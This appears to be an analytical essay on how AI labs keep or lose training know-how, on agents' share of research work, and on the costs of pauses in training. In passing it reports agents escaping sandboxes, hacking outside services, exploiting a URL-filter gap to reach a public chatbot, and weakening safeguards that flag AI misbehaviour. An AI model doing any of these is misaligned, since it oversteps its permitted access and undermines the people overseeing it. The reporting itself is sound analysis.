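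Copying probably explains only part of how closely Moonshot follows. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights just 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1. McGrew says a big pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months, so answers from Fable 5.1 could have affected only the last stages of Kimi's training. Older Claude models could have contributed earlier, but the volumes are small. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 2 billion tokens, about 1/8,000 of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. That can make a big difference in post-training, where a lab teaches the model how to approach a task, but it can't replace pretraining, so Moonshot must have been able to produce a strong base model of its own.

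Finished answers also leave out much of what made them good. McGrew noted that human writing usually gives the conclusion without the thinking that led to it. OpenAI's reasoning models had to learn that thinking through reinforcement learning. A lab that sees only a rival's final answers is likewise missing the thinking behind them.

A newcomer can skip even more by downloading an open-weight model and building on it. McGrew gives an example from robotics. OpenAI spent years teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, but newer companies need only months to teach robots a wide range of jobs, such as folding laundry and packing eggs, because they start from existing AI models. Most companies that want a capable model have no reason to learn pretraining. This probably makes the know-how rarer, because fewer teams will practise it.

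### What AI agents do at OpenAI

Until recently, documents and code needed a person to apply them. Labs now have AI agents that can read the notes, run the code and watch the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) put the figure at 5.7 days per researcher by October.

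In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

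OpenAI gets figures like these by having another AI agent review records of its researchers' sessions and judge how each task turned out. According to the September report, the agent also estimates how long a person would have needed, which OpenAI uses to measure difficulty, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an unclear outcome. OpenAI updated the method for its November comparison over time, in which the success rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so some of the rise may come from better choices.

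Leaving out the unclear cases can change the measured success rate considerably. Suppose 70 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome, and 55 of those succeed. The success rate is then 79%. If half of the other 30 also succeeded, the true rate would be 70%.

The 79% figure for monitoring is also hard to interpret, because training runs are healthy most of the time. If four checks in five found a healthy run, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80% of the time without catching a single fault. OpenAI's agents are surely doing better than that, but the figure doesn't show how many real faults they missed or how many false alarms they raised. Those two numbers would be the most useful here, because knowing which alarms to act on looked like the most tacit part of the engineers' job. They would help show whether agents can now do it as well as a veteran, or whether it is still a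 skill that only people hold.

Agents are better at watching a run than at writing the code for running models, which has to be both correct and very fast on particular chips. A lab can't tell whether this code is fast enough by reading it. Agents' weakness at writing it also affects training, because reinforcement learning needs the same kind of code to generate the model's answers.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with the task lengths that benchmark trends would imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's actual work. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, but much of the know-how in a real lab is about what to do without either.

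Agents have nevertheless started to contribute ideas as well as labour. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, but one had "no confidence" that their own advantage over the agents in ideas would last.

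### Can agents preserve what a team knows?

One way to give an agent a team's experience is to have someone on the team write instructions for it to follow. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of Codex users work with "skills", which are shareable instructions for complicated jobs. Experts now have a much better reason to write down what they know, because an agent will use new instructions on its next task, whereas colleagues may never read a handbook.

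The other way is to learn from what experts do, without asking them to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on maths tutoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o a set of 320 short conversations, each ending with a child's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. They asked it to work out the steps the experts were following. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that an earlier team had produced by interviewing four expert tutors at length. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths replied to new mistakes, using GPT-4o's steps, the earlier guide or no guide.

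Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on a ten-point scale. With the guide from the interviews, the gap was 0.43. With the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to be meaningful. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, that guide worked no better than the one from the interviews, so the benefit came from the record of what the experts had done.

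This is encouraging for a lab that wants to keep its know-how, because engineers leave a detailed record in code, chat messages and logs. But GPT-4o's guide mainly made replies kinder than the interview guide did, and was not significantly better at making them useful. The gain in kindness probably came from its separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and ending with encouragement. The interview guide also mentioned encouraging and motivating the student, but only in lists of ten options under broader steps. So the model gave more prominence to something the experts had already said, and the study doesn't show that it can recover knowledge that nobody could put into words. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although the researchers got consistent results with other models.

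Training runs would provide far fewer examples than the tutoring study, which had 320 cases of an expert and a novice responding to the same mistake. A lab does perhaps three big pretraining runs a year, and no log records what a novice would have done when a veteran decided to carry on. Smaller runs could provide more cases, but not of the faults that appear only at full size.

Chatterji and colleagues describe how NotCo, a Chilean food company, gets round this by keeping people involved. NotCo built an AI system called Giuseppe to design plant-based versions of animal products. One of its early milk recipes contained dill, which turned the milk green. Giuseppe had plenty of data on the chemistry of dill, but none showing that milk should be white. Chefs then tasted and corrected its recipes, more than a hundred a month by 2021, and NotCo fed their judgements back into the system. Giuseppe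 eventually found a combination of pineapple and cabbage that worked. NotCo now sells access to Giuseppe, so other companies can use some of what the chefs knew without the chefs being there.

The case relies largely on news reports and company announcements, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it. It still suggests that a lab relying on its records is most likely to lose the knowledge everyone takes for granted, because people write down what surprised them and rarely what seems obvious. The lab discovers the gap when something goes wrong, and it then needs somebody who can recognise the fault.

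### What happens to the people

Agents may preserve a team's know-how while making its members worse at the job. OpenAI's September report contains a small sign of this. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined.

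This benefits OpenAI because its experts can spend the time improving their systems. But office hours also let newcomers watch an expert diagnose a fault, and helped both find out who knew what. If people learn tacit skills mainly by working beside someone who has them, the next group of engineers will have fewer chances to learn them. However, every session with an agent leaves a written record, unlike a conversation in someone's office. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger at an AI lab.

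The clearest evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. All 19 doctors were very experienced. Patients were not assigned at random, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the drop.

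*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning a new skill, rather than losing one they already had, as those doctors were. In the study, 52 programmers completed tasks with a code library that was new to them, and half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that matters most when a training run goes wrong. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. But programmers who asked it for explanations learned more than those who just had it write the code, so the effect on a team's learning depends on how the team works with its agents.

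Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Few engineers could now write the low-level instructions that their code compiles to, and laboratories no longer depend on one technician who is unusually good at copying DNA. Losing the ability to diagnose training runs is more worrying, because agents still fail often. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one intervention by a person who noticed that the agent was going wrong and knew what it should do instead.

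OpenAI's researchers already value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier agents for three months. A lab that made that trade would get more done but would have fewer people who could take over when an agent got stuck. The agents also need watching. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened the safeguards the company uses to flag bad behaviour by AI. A team that has handed the whole training stack to its agents may be slow to spot a change like that, because the people who would have recognised it have stopped reading the code.

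## What a deliberate pause in training would erode

OpenAI briefly halted some of its training twice in 2026 because its AI agents had escaped environments that should have contained them. Proposed pauses range from a two-week wait to a ban with no end date. How much know-how a lab would lose depends on how long it stops and on what its engineers are still allowed to do in the meantime.

### OpenAI's two halts

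In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced on August 18, was part of the same response. Many jobs involving Astra, its next model, stayed on hold longer while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

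The September halt was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon linked the halt to the agents' behaviour on US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier, but OpenAI attributed it in its own report to the September 20 escape.

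OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the halt lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI announced the wider pause only on September 25, so much of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

In its August post, OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't mention engineers losing skill or how long research took to return to its normal speed. Research before and after the September halt can't be compared cleanly either, because OpenAI decided not to restart the run that had caused the halt. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company planned a new run with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task.

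A loss of skill would also be hard to detect, because OpenAI resumed work with heavier safeguards. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, so with a fixed number of chips it can do about 17% less of that work. A slowdown of that size would hide any plausible effect of two weeks without practice.

### Delays, waits and bans

Anthropic was slower to hold back. In August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September, Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, 北京商报 reported.

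On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This delays one large run but doesn't stop Anthropic's other training or its research.

Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever more capable successors. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

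A wait of this kind restricts only the use of one finished model. Engineers can keep training models, with older ones to help them, so they should retain much more of their know-how through a 90-day wait than through a 90-day halt in training.

Amodei's ideas for slowing the whole field would interrupt practice more. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two. A government could limit the compute that labs use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards labs for making their models safer. Every team would still be training something under a compute limit, but a blocked lab might wait a long time for its next large run if the safety problem proved hard.

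OpenAI has proposed something similar. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before they go further. The proposal doesn't specify the exact thresholds.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, because its halt on advanced development has no end date and could last for years.

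### What the forgetting formula predicts

For a complete stop, the formula that economists use for factories gives a rough idea of the loss. With the same illustrative values as before, a retention rate of 0.96 a month and a learning exponent of 0.32, the labour needed for the next unit changes after $t$ months by a factor of

$$\frac{c(t)}{c(0)} = \left(0.96^{\,t}\right)^{-0.32}$$

| Length of a complete stop | Comparable case | Experience left | Rise in unit cost |
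|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September halt | 99% | 0.5% |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's pretraining delay | 95% | 1.8% |
| 3 months | The longest wait Amodei suggests, if it stopped all training | 88% | 4% |
| 1 year | A short legal pause | 61% | 17% |
| 2 years | A long legal pause | 38% | 37% |

An 11-day stop would make an engineer lose about 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. This overestimates the loss at OpenAI, whose staff kept working on the training stack throughout.

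The figures for long pauses are much less certain, because economists dispute the retention rate used to calculate them. A three-month stop would raise costs by 32% instead of 4% under the highest estimate of forgetting at the wartime shipyards, and not at all under the estimate for the components factory.

### What would make the loss smaller or larger

Letting a lab train small models would make a big difference. Suppose that it does as much work as usual during a pause, but each small run adds only a fraction $\theta$ of the experience that a large one would. If the lab had been working at a steady pace before the pause, its remaining experience after $t$ months is

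$$\frac{K(t)}{K(0)} = \theta + (1-\theta)\,0.96^{\,t}$$

If $\theta$ is 0.5, the lab would still have 69% of its experience after two years, and its costs would have risen by 13% instead of 37%. Two years with small runs would therefore do less damage than one year with none. However long the pause lasted, the lab would keep at least half its experience, and its costs would never rise by more than 25%.

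If $\theta$ is only 0.2, the rise after two years is 25%. The true value of $\theta$ is unknown, but a ban's size limit could easily affect a lab's know-how more than an extra year of pause would.

Keeping the staff matters just as much. If six people hold equal shares of a lab's pretraining experience and two leave, the lab loses a third of that experience, which by the formula raises costs by 14%, as much as ten months of complete idleness. A long pause would give staff a reason to leave, because they could no longer do the work they joined to do, and the lab might struggle to pay them without new models to sell.

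Staff can also lose practice without leaving a company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to safety and security work indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves could erode more pretraining skill than the six-week delay. If Lambert is right that labs can't easily expand the group that makes the final decisions on a model, moving a few of its members to other work could be a serious loss.

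The people who moved can still answer their old colleagues' questions, though, and Anthropic can move them back. Many will be securing or monitoring the same systems they used to build. The delay is also well timed, because it comes before a run instead of interrupting one. Benkard's footnote about the P-3 patrol plane suggests that a stop between projects does much less harm than a stop partway through one. OpenAI's September halt interrupted runs in progress, although a training run can recover more easily than an assembly line because copies of the model are saved.

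Safety rules could even help a lab preserve what it knows. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Engineers who have to explain in writing why a run is safe will probably record decisions they would otherwise keep in their heads. These documents would help more with containing a model than with making it more capable, so they would preserve only part of the know-how.

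AI agents complicate the estimate most, because a stored model doesn't lose its skills during a pause. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal repositories, according to Fudan University's summary of a company document. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If a lab could switch the same agents back on after two years, much of its coding ability would return on the first day, although the agents would be out of date on new chips and software.

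AI models should also speed up the recovery. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI's help explained much of the change (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If relearning sped up as much, a recovery that would have taken six months would take three. This is optimistic because some of the skills to be relearned, such as deciding whether to stop a run over an odd-looking curve, are not well-specified tasks.

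The rules of a pause determine whether staff can use these agents. OpenAI's September halt covered tool use by its most capable models, so engineers presumably had to repair the gap in their defences without their best agents. A lab that depended heavily on agents would find a long halt of that kind much harder than a ban on large training runs alone. But its engineers would have to do more of the work themselves, which might restore some of the skill they had neglected while relying on agents.

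### Losing time and losing skill

When AI executives warn about the downsides of pausing, they mostly mean falling behind competitors. OpenAI describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. It argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, which is partly why it wants shared thresholds. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

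On those figures, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12% to 23% of the lead over China. The lead over China may be smaller, since by Raschka's figures it is only about three months for public models, though Amodei may also be counting American labs' unreleased models.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic because it counts six weeks without one large run as six weeks without progress. A lab can use the time to improve its data, test designs on a scaling ladder and post-train the base model it already has. If the lab stopped releasing models, rivals that learn from them would also have less to copy.

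Forgetting adds little to the time lost in a pause. If developing a model normally takes six months and the extra labour translates directly into extra time, the 1.8% rise in cost after a six-week stop would add about three days to the 42-day delay. After a two-year stop, the 37% rise would add just over two months to the 24-month delay. Even if the true rate of forgetting is several times higher, a lab that stops alone for a few months should worry much more about its rivals' progress than about lost skill.

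If every lab stopped together, their staff would lose just as much skill as if one lab had stopped alone, but none would fall behind the others, and their methods would go out of date more slowly. In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier labs to agree on a framework for slowing down that third parties could verify. Such an agreement faces large political obstacles. Condon reported that President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. Amodei thinks that pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

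Critics of Amodei's plan think he gives up too much for speed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China. But he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants labs to stop altogether. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Anthropic's 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, if rivals observed them too.

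No one in this debate seems to be emphasizing the risk that a lab would make more mistakes on restarting. Someone should, because it is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and human reviewers received it within another three. A team that had lost the people who understood its systems might take longer to work out what such an alarm meant. After a long pause, the team might also be overconfident, as American weapons designers were after the testing pause that began in 1958.

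A pause also gives a lab time to reduce that risk. Anthropic used its delay to put more people on security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The count doesn't show how serious the issues were. But a lab could plausibly come back from a short pause slightly worse at training models and much better at containing them, which would be a good trade if the problem was containment.

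### Could forgetting make a pause harder to break?

If labs lost skill during an agreed pause, anyone who broke the agreement would need longer to produce a dangerous model, and the others would have more time to notice and respond. This case for treating erosion as a benefit extends MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about the uninvention of nuclear weapons, but it has no obvious advocate among people who want to slow AI down. They usually want time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slower progress would let risk prevention keep up, and the New York letter makes a similar case.

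The idea is sound, but the benefit would be small. Suppose again that a practised lab needs six months to build a new frontier model, and that inspectors need two months to detect a secret attempt. They would then have four months to respond before the model was finished. If a two-year pause had made every lab 37% slower, the work would take about eight months, and the inspectors would have about six months to respond.

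Those two extra months would not reduce the cheat's advantage over labs that started only after detecting it. If $D$ is the time needed for detection and $R$ is the time a lab needs to build the model, the cheat's lead is

$$\text{lead} = D + R_{\text{others}} - R_{\text{cheat}}$$

If all the labs have lost the same amount of skill, the two values of $R$ cancel out, and the lead is two months with or without forgetting. If the cheating lab has secretly kept its team in practice, it needs only six months while the others need eight. Its lead then doubles to four months, so forgetting would put the labs that kept the agreement further behind.

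Small training runs are easier to hide than large ones, so secret practice is a realistic problem. A pause that let everyone train small models openly would reduce the advantage of practising in secret, but it would also preserve the skill whose loss was supposed to make the pause last. A pause that everyone expected to end would also preserve that skill, because each lab would have good reason to keep its team together and ready to restart.

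Anyone who broke the pause might not need much skill. They could resume training from a saved copy of an old model, with working code and AI agents to help run it, and OpenAI's staff thought that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. Chips would be harder to do without. A frontier training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could detect more easily than a group of specialists meeting in an ordinary office.
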